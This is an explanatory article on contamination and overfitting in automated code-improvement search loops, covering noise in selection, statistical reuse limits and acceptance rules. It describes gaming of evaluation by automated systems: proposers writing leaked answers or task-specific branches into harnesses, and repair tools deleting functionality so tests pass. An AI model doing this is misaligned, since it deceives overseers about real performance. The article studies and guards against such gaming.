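# Benchmark contamination and overfitting in automated code-improvement search

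## How a code-improvement search loop works and where its score can mislead

Automated code-improvement search improves a program without a human programmer writing each change. A language model proposes edits to the program, a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks with automatic grading) scores each edited version, and the model then edits the best-scoring versions further. Benchmark contamination occurs when the program or the model gets answers to the benchmark's tasks, or data that reveal them, without solving the tasks. Overfitting is the wider problem of a program getting better at the benchmark's particular tasks without getting better at the kind of work the benchmark is meant to represent.

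Most of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models that act over many steps, running commands and reading the output. The prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model make up its *harness*. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the harness produced a sixfold difference in performance on one benchmark with the same model. Engineers have mostly tuned harnesses by hand, reading failed attempts and changing whatever seemed to be at fault. A *search loop* automates that job. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever the search finds must be saved as text or code in a file.

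### One round

Each round starts from the *incumbent*, the loop's current best version of the program. The loop runs the incumbent on the *search set*, the benchmark tasks whose scores guide the search, and saves a record of every attempt. A language model then summarizes what went wrong in these records. For example, the agent might have stopped before running its tests on one task, while on another a long printout might have pushed the instructions out of the model's context. The *proposer*, the language model that writes the code changes, reads the summary and produces one or more *candidates*, each a changed version of the program. The loop runs the candidates on the same search set, and the best scorer becomes the next incumbent.

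Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, write down the selection rule that most harness-search methods share. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$H_{t+1}=\arg\max_{H'\in\,\mathcal{C}_t\cup\{H_t\}}\hat S(H'),\qquad \hat S(H)=\frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r\big(x,\tau_x^{(j)}\big).$$

Here $H_t$ is the incumbent in round $t$, and $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of candidates that the proposer wrote in that round. $D$ is the search set, $|D|$ is the number of tasks in it, and $x$ is a single task. The program attempts each task $k$ times. $\tau_x^{(j)}$ is the full record of attempt $j$ at task $x$, and $r$ is the grade for that attempt, a number between 0 and 1. $\hat S$ is the mean grade over all attempts. It estimates $S$, the average that the program would reach over infinitely many runs, and can differ between runs of the same program because language models behave randomly.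 The comparison includes the incumbent, so it keeps its place when no candidate beats it.

In a hypothetical evaluation of 89 tasks with two attempts each, the incumbent passes 132 of 178 attempts, or 74.2%. Candidate A passes 130 and candidate B passes 135, or 75.8%, so the next round builds on B's code. Evaluations are expensive, which keeps $k$, the number of attempts per task, small. Xia and colleagues used two attempts per task for coding and office work and four for engineering design. A ten-round harness search by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), described in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, took about 32 hours.

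An ordinary benchmark test happens once, after the program is finished. Xia and colleagues point out that the search loop instead reuses the same tasks adaptively, with each round's candidates depending on measurements from earlier rounds.

Real systems add to the basic cycle. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides it into four stages: diagnose failures, propose edits, validate, and deploy. To pass validation, the modified code must run and do no worse on a separate set of tasks. The bare rule above requires only a higher score on the search set.

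### What the loops edit and what their proposers read

*Harness search* changes an agent's harness but not its model. In Meta-Harness, built by Lee and colleagues, each harness is a single Python file and the proposer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The proposer can use ordinary terminal commands to search folders containing the source code, scores and full execution records of all earlier candidates. In the most demanding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files per round. It can start from any earlier version, and where an experiment has a separate test set, it never sees the results on that set. On a text-classification problem, candidates had a median accuracy of 34.6% when the proposer saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries, and 50.0% when it had access to the full records. These accuracies were measured on the search set, so they show how fast the search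 improved but little about how well its results carry over to other tasks. The full records help the proposer find general faults, but they also contain the details of each search task, which the proposer can overfit to.

Lin and colleagues give their proposer more organized information. Their harness has seven types of component, kept in separate files: system prompt, tool descriptions, tool implementations, middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps), skills, sub-agent settings and long-term memory. The proposer reads an overview of the whole benchmark and a report on each task, including whether the agent passed, and can check claims against the original records. For each edit, it must predict which tasks the edit should fix and which it might break. The next round compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work. The grading code and the model's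 settings are read-only.

*Self-modifying coding agents* propose changes to their own code, so the loop needs no separate proposer. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that had two tools and had it rewrite its own code repository. Their system keeps an *archive* of earlier versions, from which the loop picks parents for new candidates. A selected parent reads the logs of its own benchmark evaluation, proposes a feature and implements it in its own code. The offspring enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score, falls with the number of offspring it already has, and never reaches zero. The loop therefore has no single incumbent, and a mediocre early version can be an ancestor of the best final agent. After 80 rounds, the best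 agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in the evaluated part of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%, while a variant that always branched from the top scorer reached 39.7%. The agent cannot rewrite the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, which lie outside its own code.

*Evolutionary search for algorithms* instead improves a program that solves one stated problem, such as packing circles into a square. In the best-known system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a problem description, a typically naive initial program, and an evaluator that scores solutions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system samples earlier programs and prompts, language models write modifications, and only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database. To keep the population varied, an island model evolves separate groups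 of programs side by side, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, sorted for instance by length or complexity. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among the open-source systems that followed, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which uses islands. AlphaEvolve's proposer receives far less context than the one in Meta-Harness. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation yields about 22,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one) in AlphaEvolve and up to 10 million in Meta-Harness, their own system.

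*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changing an agent from changing the program that an agent writes, and places AlphaEvolve in the second category. The distinction affects which gains can be false. If the aim is to pack circles more densely and the evaluator checks the packing correctly, a denser packing is a real result, however odd the code that found it. Such an evaluator is hard to write, though. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent months discovering the constraints that led the system to valid solutions.

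Overfitting becomes a problem again when the evolved program has to handle new inputs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) used a programming contest's private tests to rescore programs that four such systems had evolved for the contest's problems. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points; OpenEvolve gained 1,606 on the same problem. The sample is small (30 run-problem pairs), but the public score was clearly a poor guide to the private one.

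### Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified

Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this literature, has 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a command-line terminal. Each task comes as a container, a sealed software environment with a task description, a working directory and a set of unit tests that the agent cannot see. The agent types commands until it decides to stop, and the task counts as solved only if all the tests then pass. The score is the share of tasks solved, so one task is worth about 1.1 percentage points.

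Lee and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used version 2 of the benchmark, which also has 89 tasks, and both searched and reported on all 89. Their headline results, 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 77.0% with GPT-5.4 respectively, are therefore scores on the search set. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is small and expensive, so setting tasks aside would weaken the signal that guides the search, and that teams on the public leaderboard already tune their harnesses to it by hand. They describe common practice fairly, and they inspected the resulting code for task-specific text, but they have no score on *held-out tasks*, meaning tasks that the search never sees or scores, to compare with the 76.4%. Lin and colleagues did run their finished harness on a second benchmark, where it solved 75.6% of the tasks against 75.2% for the starting harness, a much smaller gain than the 7.3 points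 on Terminal-Bench.

That second benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software through 500 tasks, all in Python. The agent receives a bug report or request from GitHub, the code-hosting site, along with the project's code as it stood at the time, and must produce a patch. The patch must pass existing tests that failed on the old code as well as tests that already passed, so a patch that fixes the reported problem but breaks other tested behavior earns no credit. "Verified" means that human reviewers tried to remove unsolvable tasks from a larger collection. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark as a search set, whereas Xia and colleagues searched on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and kept SWE-bench Verified for the final check.

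Hidden tests make both benchmarks hard to game. But tests check only the behaviour their writers thought of, as Zhou and colleagues note, and a patch that passes can still be poor or insecure.

### Contamination in training and contamination in the search

Contamination usually refers to benchmark tasks and their solutions entering a model's training data before any search begins. The model's developer collects text from the internet that includes them, and the model later recalls solutions it should have worked out. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench is likely in the training data of current models. They also ran their system on Polyglot, a less widely used benchmark of tasks in several programming languages, which they thought was less likely to be in that data.

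Training-time contamination distorts the gain measured in a search less than it distorts the scores themselves. The starting program and every candidate use the same model weights, so memorised answers raise both the first score and the last. Contamination can still inflate the gain, because an edit that only helps the model recall a memorised patch more reliably will count as an improvement.

Search-time contamination puts answers into files that the loop writes, leaving the model's weights unchanged. An answer may be in the code, as a line that prints the expected output of one task. If the harness keeps a notes file between tasks, the answer may be in a note recording which setting made a certain test pass. It may also be in the archive, where the proposer can find the correct result in an old candidate's record fifteen rounds later. This contamination is easier to remove than contamination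 in the weights, because a person can delete a line from a file. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that hard-coded answers in a harness are visible on inspection, unlike overfitting in weights. But the contamination stays in the harness when someone switches to a new model.

Contamination and overfitting can also occur together. A proposer whose training data included the benchmark may write a memorized solution into the harness without having found it in the logs, so blocking access to the answer files would not prevent this.

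### Three sources of false gain

Pelleriti and colleagues say a score can rise because of new algorithmic structure, retuning of an existing strategy, recombination of ideas the model had already learned, or overfitting to the evaluator. An agent's new harness may also produce a real gain, but only by using more computing time on each task. Other increases reflect no improvement and come from chance, task-specific content or benchmark-wide shortcuts.

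A score can also mislead by chance, even when the code has no fault. If candidate B, which passed 135 attempts to the incumbent's 132, had only reworded a comment that the model never sees, its three extra passes would be luck. The rule would still promote it, because picking the highest score favours lucky candidates. A gap of this size is realistic. When Xia and colleagues repeatedly evaluated one unchanged harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, they found that two evaluations could differ by three passes. Running B again on the same tasks would probably reveal that its lead was luck.

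Gains from task-specific content persist in that rerun. Suppose a task asks the agent to open a locked file called `heron.zip`. The proposer reads in an old record that the password was "marsh88" and adds an instruction to the system prompt to try that password on `heron.zip`. This is a *leaked answer*, and the agent will now pass the task every time. A milder version is *task-specific logic*, such as a branch that doubles the time limit whenever the task description contains the words "legacy Fortran build". The branch doesn't reveal an answer, but it helps on one task in the search set and on hardly any others. The gain from either change would largely disappear on fresh tasks from the same benchmark.

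A *benchmark-wide shortcut* passes even that test. Suppose the way a benchmark's makers collected its repair tasks means that the fault is always in the most recently edited file. A candidate adds a rule to look for the fault only in that file. The rule doesn't refer to any specific task or contain any answers, and it works just as well on tasks the makers held back, because they collected those the same way. It fails when someone uses the agent on a project where the fault is in a file that hasn't been edited recently.

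## Why repeated scoring on the same tasks inflates the result

Luck can raise a search score even when every candidate is only as good as the program it came from. The size of the effect depends on how many candidates the loop scores and how much one program's score varies between evaluations.

### The best of many equal candidates

Take the evaluation from the earlier example, with 89 tasks and two attempts at each, and a program that passes 74% of its attempts on average. If all 178 attempts were independent and had the same 74% chance of passing, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true average) would be

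$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74\times 0.26}{178}}\approx 0.033,$$

or 3.3 points. Now suppose that a search produces 40 candidates and none of them changes anything that matters. Forty is a realistic number, since the coding run of Xia and colleagues had 20 rounds with two candidates each. The 40 scores scatter around 74%, and the loop promotes the highest. For 40 independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum lies 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore looks about 7 points better than it is, and the loop reports roughly 81% for a program that passes 74% of the time.

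The figure of 3.3 points is an upper bound, because benchmark tasks differ in difficulty and the loop uses the same ones every time. A task that the agent always passes adds nothing to the variation between evaluations, and neither does a task that it always fails. If task $x$ has its own pass probability $p_x$, with mean $\bar p$ over the tasks, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)-\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}{k\,|D|}},$$

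which equals the simple binomial value only when all tasks are equally hard. Imagine that the agent always passes 63 of the 89 tasks, always fails 20, and has an even chance on the other six. Its average is still 74.2%, but only 12 of the 178 attempts can vary, and the standard error falls to about 1 point. The best of 40 equal candidates then looks 2.2 points better than it is, a lead of about four passes. (Both calculations assume independent attempts. A server failure that spoils many attempts at once would widen the spread.)

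Measured values fall between these two cases. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly evaluated the same agents on 53 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, with one attempt per task. The median standard deviation was 3.5 to 4.0 points for each of three models, while the binomial formula would give 6 to 7. For 178 attempts on a similar mix of tasks, their figures correspond to a standard deviation of about 2 points.

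| Equal candidates scored | Expected false lead, 1-point error | 2-point error | 3.3-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

The false lead grows slowly with the number of candidates, and most of it comes from the early ones. Going from two candidates to ten adds more to it than going from 40 to 100.

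Candidates in a real search differ in quality, so the winner's lead usually comes from both better code and luck. If the candidates' true averages have a standard deviation of 1 point and the evaluation error has a standard deviation of 2 points, then on average only a fifth of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real ($1^2/(1^2+2^2)$). With 40 candidates, the winner would appear to lead by 4.8 points, but its true lead would be about 1 point.

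Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills (short instruction documents for an agent) and ran each one 16 times on ten Terminal-Bench tasks. Picking the best skill for each task raised the estimated success rate from 49.2%, the average for a single skill, to 61.8%. They then calculated the curve that 100 identical skills would have produced under the same procedure. The real skills ended only about 3.3 points above that curve, so most of the 12.6-point rise would have appeared even if the skills had been interchangeable. The pool did contain good skills, but they were hard to recognise. When a selector saw one attempt per skill, it preferred the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. A loop that scores 178 attempts has far more evidence and should choose better.

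### When each proposal depends on earlier scores

The arithmetic so far would apply even if someone had written all 40 candidates in advance. In a search loop, the proposer writes each candidate after seeing how the earlier ones did. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, express this dependence for machine-learning competitions as

$$f_t=\mathcal A(f_1,R_1,\dots,f_{t-1},R_{t-1}),$$

where $f_t$ is submission number $t$, $R_i$ is the score reported for submission $i$, and $\mathcal A$ is whatever procedure the contestant follows. The scores contain information about the test data, and through $\mathcal A$ that information enters the next submission. The test data then no longer give an unbiased measurement of it.

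Suppose a proposer tries 30 unrelated sentences in a system prompt, one at a time. Each slightly changes the agent's behavior, which helps on some tasks and hurts on others, with no benefit overall. On the 89 search tasks, ten of the sentences raise the score. The proposer combines those ten into one prompt, which the loop scores on the same 89 tasks. If each sentence's effect on a given task is stable, the combined prompt beats the incumbent, and does so again on a rerun, because the ten sentences suit these particular tasks. On new tasks they help about as often as they hurt. A reader of the code would find nothing wrong, because no sentence names a task or contains an answer.

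The same thing happens in ordinary statistics. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites a simulation known as Freedman's paradox. An analyst picks the variables that correlate with an outcome, then uses the same data to fit a regression on those variables. The analyst finds significant relationships even when the simulated data contain none.

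The possible error also grows faster when candidates are adapted to earlier scores. For $k$ candidates fixed in advance and scored on $n$ independently drawn tasks, the largest error is on the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, so going from 40 candidates to 4,000 multiplies it by 1.5. Blum and Hardt note that on a leaderboard that reports a score for every submission, the error can grow with $\sqrt k$ once contestants adapt to the scores. The same increase in submissions would multiply it by 10. This is a worst case, in which the contestant exploits the feedback as well as possible.

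Dwork and colleagues bound the risk of a misleading result by the amount of feedback the analyst has received. If everything the analyst has learned from the data fits into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible histories, and so at most $2^b$ versions of the next analysis. If each version has probability at most $\beta$ of being misleading, the chance that the one the analyst runs is misleading is at most $2^b\beta$. Keeping the feedback short therefore limits the risk, however the analyst uses that feedback.

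On a benchmark of 89 tasks, this allowance runs out almost immediately. For a program chosen without any feedback, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that its score over 89 independently drawn tasks is more than 10 points from its expected value at no more than 34%. Two bits of feedback multiply that bound by four, which takes it past 100% and makes it useless. A single total over 178 attempts carries up to seven and a half bits, and a list of which attempts passed carries up to 178. The full execution records that some proposers read contain far more. This doesn't prove that the proposer overfits, but bounds of this kind can't rule it out.

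### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Both 2015 papers propose making test data reusable by limiting the information each evaluation returns. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the analyst can study freely and a *holdout* that only the algorithm can read.

1. The analyst submits a function that gives every data point a value between 0 and 1, for instance whether a program handles that case correctly.
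2. The algorithm calculates the function's mean on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two means are close, the analyst receives only a confirmation, which is one bit of information.
4. If they are far apart, the analyst learns that the function overfits and receives a mean to which the algorithm has added carefully calibrated random noise.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Here it stops the analyst from working out individual holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that with $n$ cases in the holdout, the algorithm can answer a number of queries exponential in $n$, provided the analyst's functions overfit at most about $n^2$ times. Queries that pass the check barely reduce the holdout's reliability because they reveal almost nothing about its cases.

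In code-improvement search, the search tasks would be the training set and a separate group of tasks would be the holdout. A candidate that passes 80% of the search tasks and 79% of the holdout tasks would be confirmed. One that passes 80% and 70% would be flagged, but the proposer would not learn which holdout tasks the candidate had failed.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's mechanism, needs only one set of test data. They designed it for the public leaderboards of competitions such as those on Kaggle, a platform where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see a score each time. The mechanism measures loss, so lower is better, and has one setting, the step size $\eta$:

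$$R_t=\begin{cases}[R_S(f_t)]_\eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta,\\[2pt] R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$R_S(f_t)$ is the measured loss of the new submission, and $[\cdot]_\eta$ means rounding to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. If the submission beats the previous best by more than $\eta$, the contestant sees its rounded score. Otherwise, the contestant sees the previous best score again and cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

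With $\eta=0.02$, the incumbent in the earlier example fails 46 of 178 attempts, and the board shows a loss of 0.26. Candidate B fails 43, a loss of 0.242. This is not below $0.26-0.02=0.24$, so the board still shows 0.26 and the proposer gets no information about the three extra passes. A candidate that fails 39 attempts has a loss of 0.219, and the board changes to 0.22.

Loss can't fall below zero and every update lowers it by at least $\eta$, so there can be at most about $1/\eta$ updates, however many submissions arrive. This keeps the history of feedback short, which lets Blum and Hardt bound the error with the same kind of counting argument as Dwork and colleagues. After $k$ submissions, the best score on the board differs from the true loss of the best submission by at most the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, with high probability. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can do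 better than the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. The guarantee covers only the best score. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can provide accurate estimates for every submission for much more than $n^2$ adaptive submissions.

These results rest on assumptions that a harness search does not meet. Both papers treat the test cases as independent random draws from a fixed population. The tasks in Terminal-Bench are not a random sample of terminal work, and nobody has defined the population they would come from. Each result also requires its mechanism to be the only way to get information about the protected data, but a proposer that reads the records of failed attempts bypasses the mechanism before the first score appears.

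The Ladder's guarantee also requires a large benchmark. With 40 submissions and a step of 5 points, Blum and Hardt's bound requires about 36,000 tasks to keep the extra error to at most 5 points with 95% confidence. The bound is pessimistic, and the Ladder may work well with far fewer tasks, but the bound does not guarantee that accuracy with only 89.

Contestants with several accounts also weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A search that develops several lines of candidates in parallel, each with its own feedback, would probably have the same problem.

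### Test sets that survived heavy reuse

Reusing test sets has caused less overfitting in practice than the worst-case theory suggests. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was lower on the new images, but models that had improved on the old test set had also improved on the new one, which is hard to explain if the earlier gains came from overfitting to the old images. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in many Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting when they tested the Ladder on the real submissions to one Kaggle contest. The ordinary leaderboard's errors were mostly within the expected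 statistical range, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the ordinary one.

Adaptive reuse does not have to ruin a benchmark. Contestants try sensible ideas rather than optimal attacks, and sensible ideas tend to work on new data too. The same may be true when a language model proposes a general repair, such as checking that an output file exists before stopping. Harness searches also test only 40 candidates, while a popular contest may receive thousands of submissions.

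Other differences suggest that code search is more prone to inflated scores. Kaggle contestants work from training data and never see the correct labels of the test cases. Their only feedback is a score of limited precision, and Kaggle restricts how often they may resubmit. A harness proposer typically reads the records of every search task. The image test sets also had thousands of cases, while the code search used 89 tasks. Finally, a finished classifier always gives the same prediction for the same image, so resubmitting it cannot raise its score by luck, whereas an agent's score varies between runs.

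Zeng and colleagues studied eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, two methods that evolve written instructions for an agent. The runs selected versions using 18 Terminal-Bench tasks, with one attempt per task, and by the end their recorded scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points. The researchers then ran every intermediate version eight more times on the same tasks, and the change in score was now between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Since the tasks were the same, overfitting to them cannot explain the loss, and the recorded improvement must have been mostly luck. Each task is worth 5.6 points, so one or two lucky passes were enough to produce it. The result is weaker evidence about larger evaluations. It also doesn't show what happens when a proposer reads the records of the tasks used for selection, since the edits in these runs were based on separate training tasks.

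Xia and colleagues ran Meta-Harness, whose proposer reads full execution records, on 120 legal tasks. It gained 3.6 points on those tasks and 2.3 points on 40 others from the same benchmark. This suggests that a proposer that reads full records can still find improvements that carry over to similar tasks, although with only 40 tasks the size of the loss is uncertain. The good record of image benchmarks therefore seems to apply here in part, but it is no reason to trust a gain of two or three points on a small search set.

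### RRSI's noise band, floor and cost limit

Current loops mostly leave the proposer's feedback unrestricted and use an acceptance rule meant to control for luck. The obvious way to do this is to repeat the evaluation, but that quickly takes a lot of compute. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three passes in 178 at the 5% significance level, a loop would need about six complete evaluations of each program if the standard error of one evaluation is 1 percentage point, and about 22 if it is 2 points.

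RRSI, the system Xia and colleagues built, instead measures the noise once, before the search starts, by evaluating the unchanged harness several times and recording how far apart the scores land. It then ignores small differences during the search. This *noise band*, written $\delta$, was 3 passes on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 5 passes out of 244 on EngDesign, an engineering benchmark. On the legal benchmark, where a model grades each document against many separate criteria, it was 60 out of roughly 14,100 verdicts. Xia and colleagues stress that nobody should tune this value, because a smaller band would raise the search score on noise alone.

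A candidate $H'$ must first reach a floor set by the best score so far, $S^*$:

$$\hat S(H')\ge S^*-\delta.$$

RRSI needs a floor because it may accept a harness that uses fewer tokens but scores slightly worse. If the loop compared each candidate only with its immediate predecessor, ten replacements that each lost two passes would lose 20 in total, though no single loss would look serious. With the floor, once a version has passed 140 attempts, no later version may pass fewer than 137. In round 8 of the coding run, the loop rejected a candidate that used 13.6% fewer tokens because it scored 2.81 points lower, a loss of five passes.

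The next rule limits what the loop will pay for a gain. Let $\Delta S$ be the candidate's gain over the incumbent, as a fraction of all attempts, and $\Delta C$ the relative increase in the tokens that the agent uses per attempt. When the gain is larger than the noise band, the candidate must satisfy

$$\Delta C\le\beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta S.$$

For coding, $\beta_0=0.10$ and $\beta_1=44.5$. One pass is $1/178$ of the score, so each additional pass raises the allowed increase in tokens by 25 percentage points from a base of 10%. A candidate with seven extra passes may therefore use up to $10+7\times25=185\%$ more tokens than the incumbent, or nearly three times as many. The loop accepted one candidate that gained seven passes and used 130% more tokens.

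This allowance is generous, and it matters that small gains cannot claim it. In the first round, the loop rejected a candidate that gained 1.69 points and used 26.1% more tokens. A gain of 1.69 points is three passes, for which the formula would have allowed an 85% increase. But three passes do not exceed the noise band, and inside the band RRSI applies a different condition:

$$w_s\,\Delta S-w_c\,\Delta C+w_n\,\nu>0.$$

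Here $\nu$ counts the kinds of structural component (tools, skills, memory or sub-agents) that the candidate changes and no accepted edit has changed before. The three weights $w_s$, $w_c$ and $w_n$ are fixed during a run. For coding, $w_s$ is zero, so a gain inside the band earns no credit, and a candidate can be accepted only by saving tokens or changing a new kind of component. The rejected candidate added a reminder to verify its work and advice on long-running jobs. It used more tokens, and any credit for novelty was too small to make up for that. Xia and colleagues do not list the values of $w_c$ and $w_n$ among their settings, which makes this part of the rule hard to reproduce.

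The band filters out many lucky candidates but not all of them. It reflects the difference between evaluations of one harness, whereas a full run has about 40 chances to produce a lucky score. In the example with six evenly balanced tasks, a candidate no better than the incumbent finishes at least four passes ahead, and so clears the band, about once in 13 comparisons. This would happen more often with a standard error of 2 points. The loop also still chooses the highest measured score among the qualifying candidates, and $S^*$ is itself the highest of many noisy scores.

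RRSI's reported gain on Terminal-Bench is 6.0 points. Among 40 equally good candidates, luck would be expected to raise the best score by 2.2 points if the error is 1 point, or by 4.3 points if it is 2, so the gain is unlikely to be luck alone. Xia and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.3 to 9.3 points, which accounts for a different draw of tasks but not for the harness having been selected by a search on those tasks.

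The acceptance rules affect which changes the search keeps. When Xia and colleagues removed them from the legal-work experiment, the search score rose from 90.5 to 91.5 and token use increased by almost half, but results on other benchmarks got worse. This is consistent with the rules mostly filtering out gains from noise and extra computing time, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the noise band from that of the cost limit or the other checks.

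### Significance tests in PACE and Veritas

Unlike a fixed band, a statistical test can account for how consistent the evidence is. *PACE* (2026) runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and compares their results in pairs, so differences in task difficulty cancel out. It then updates a running measure of evidence called an e-process, which is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the candidate is better. If the candidate isn't better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The loop can therefore check after every pair and accept the candidate as soon as the e-process reaches 20, while keeping the risk of a false acceptance to at most 5%. Clear improvements need fewer pairs than marginal ones. An ordinary test has to fix the number of pairs in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks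 good would raise its error rate.

The 5% applies to each candidate separately. If a run tested 40 worthless candidates independently at that level, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 87%. *PACE* states that it gives no bound for the whole run. It reports that a correction across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement, and that its own test made no false acceptances in a sweep of settings.

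*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that writes verifiers, which are programs that judge whether an agent has completed a task. The developers improved the harness over 32 rounds, scoring each version by how well its verdicts agreed with the official ones on four benchmarks. Every edit first had to pass an automatic check of its text. The rule for accepting edits changed twice during those rounds.

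In rounds 1 to 11, a model proposed the edits. The loop accepted an edit if average agreement on the validation tasks rose, no benchmark got worse and a set of regression checks passed. It used no significance test or second run. It accepted two edits, in rounds 3 and 4, and each added a general principle for writing verifiers.

In rounds 12 to 25, the researchers designed the edits themselves. They could adopt an edit for a single benchmark if the score change on that benchmark exceeded its noise band and a confirmation run gave a consistent result. Two edits met these conditions, each on a different benchmark, and the paper's main results exclude both benchmarks.

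For rounds 26 to 32, Zhang and colleagues set a stricter rule in advance. They used a paired permutation test, which starts from the assumption that the edit makes no difference. Under that assumption the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the test swaps them at random 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data show an improvement at least as large as the real one. The test is *task-clustered*, meaning it swaps all the results for a task together, because verdicts on the same task share its peculiarities and are not independent evidence. For example, suppose the new version does better on seven of eight tasks and worse on one, always by the same amount. Nine of the 256 possible ways to swap the labels give a result at least as good, so $p=9/256$, or 3.5%.

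If an edit's $p$ value was below 5%, the loop ran one confirmation run. It adopted the edit only if agreement improved again and the $p$ value for both runs together was below 5%. No edit in the last seven rounds met both conditions.

The counts of two, two and none don't establish that the first rule accepted edits that scored well by luck and the last one rejected them. The type of edit and usually its author changed along with the rule, and the easiest improvements may have been found first. The strict test also used little data, with 19 validation tasks on one benchmark and 42 on another, so a useful but modest edit could easily have failed. The developers later kept part of an idea that had failed under the strict rule. They told the verifier-writing agent what evidence would be available but no longer enforced its use. Removing that information lowered agreement on one benchmark from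 0.787 to 0.726, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that it was useful, although they measured this on tasks that the loop had already used for development.

The two principles accepted in rounds 3 and 4, under the weakest rule, are the only edits from the loop that affect Veritas's main results. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of removing all nine of the harness's principles, but not of removing only these two, so it is unknown whether these two were real improvements or were accepted by chance.

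None of these acceptance rules would reject an edit that contains the answer to a search task, because its gain does not come from luck.

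## Task-specific logic and leaked answers in the edited code

To catch an edit that contains a task's answer, someone has to read the *diff* (the lines a change adds and removes) or score the program on different tasks. Researchers in automated program repair had the same problem about a decade before harness search.

### Plausible and correct patches in program repair

A program-repair tool starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and searches for a change that makes every test pass. GenProg, the best-known early tool, edited C programs by deleting statements or inserting copies of others from elsewhere in the program. It then made new variants of the edited programs that passed the most tests. In 2012 its developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in open-source software.

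Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those fixes in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They call a patch *plausible* if the patched program gives the right output on every test in the suite, and *correct* if it removes the bug, including for inputs that no test covers. Of the 55 bugs, only 18 had a plausible patch and 2 had a correct one. The other 37 had counted as fixed because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. Some of these scripts checked that the program exited normally but did not check its output.

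Most of the patches only removed functionality. Deleting the code that crashes makes the test that triggered the crash pass, and the suite may have no test for what the code was supposed to do. To show what deletion alone could achieve, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, more than GenProg in both cases.

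Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same weakness with independent tests. They used nearly a thousand buggy student programs from six small assignments. Each assignment had two test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the specification and one that a tool generated from a reference solution. GenProg and a similar tool repaired the programs with one suite, and the researchers scored the results on the other. The repairs were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests passed, and a program that already passed most tests was as likely to get worse as better. Suites that covered more of the code produced better repairs. The students also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

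GenProg overfit using only a record of which tests passed and which statements each test executed. A language model that reads the task, the failed attempt and the test output can write the answer into the code, as well as delete code that makes tests fail.

### Branches written for particular tasks

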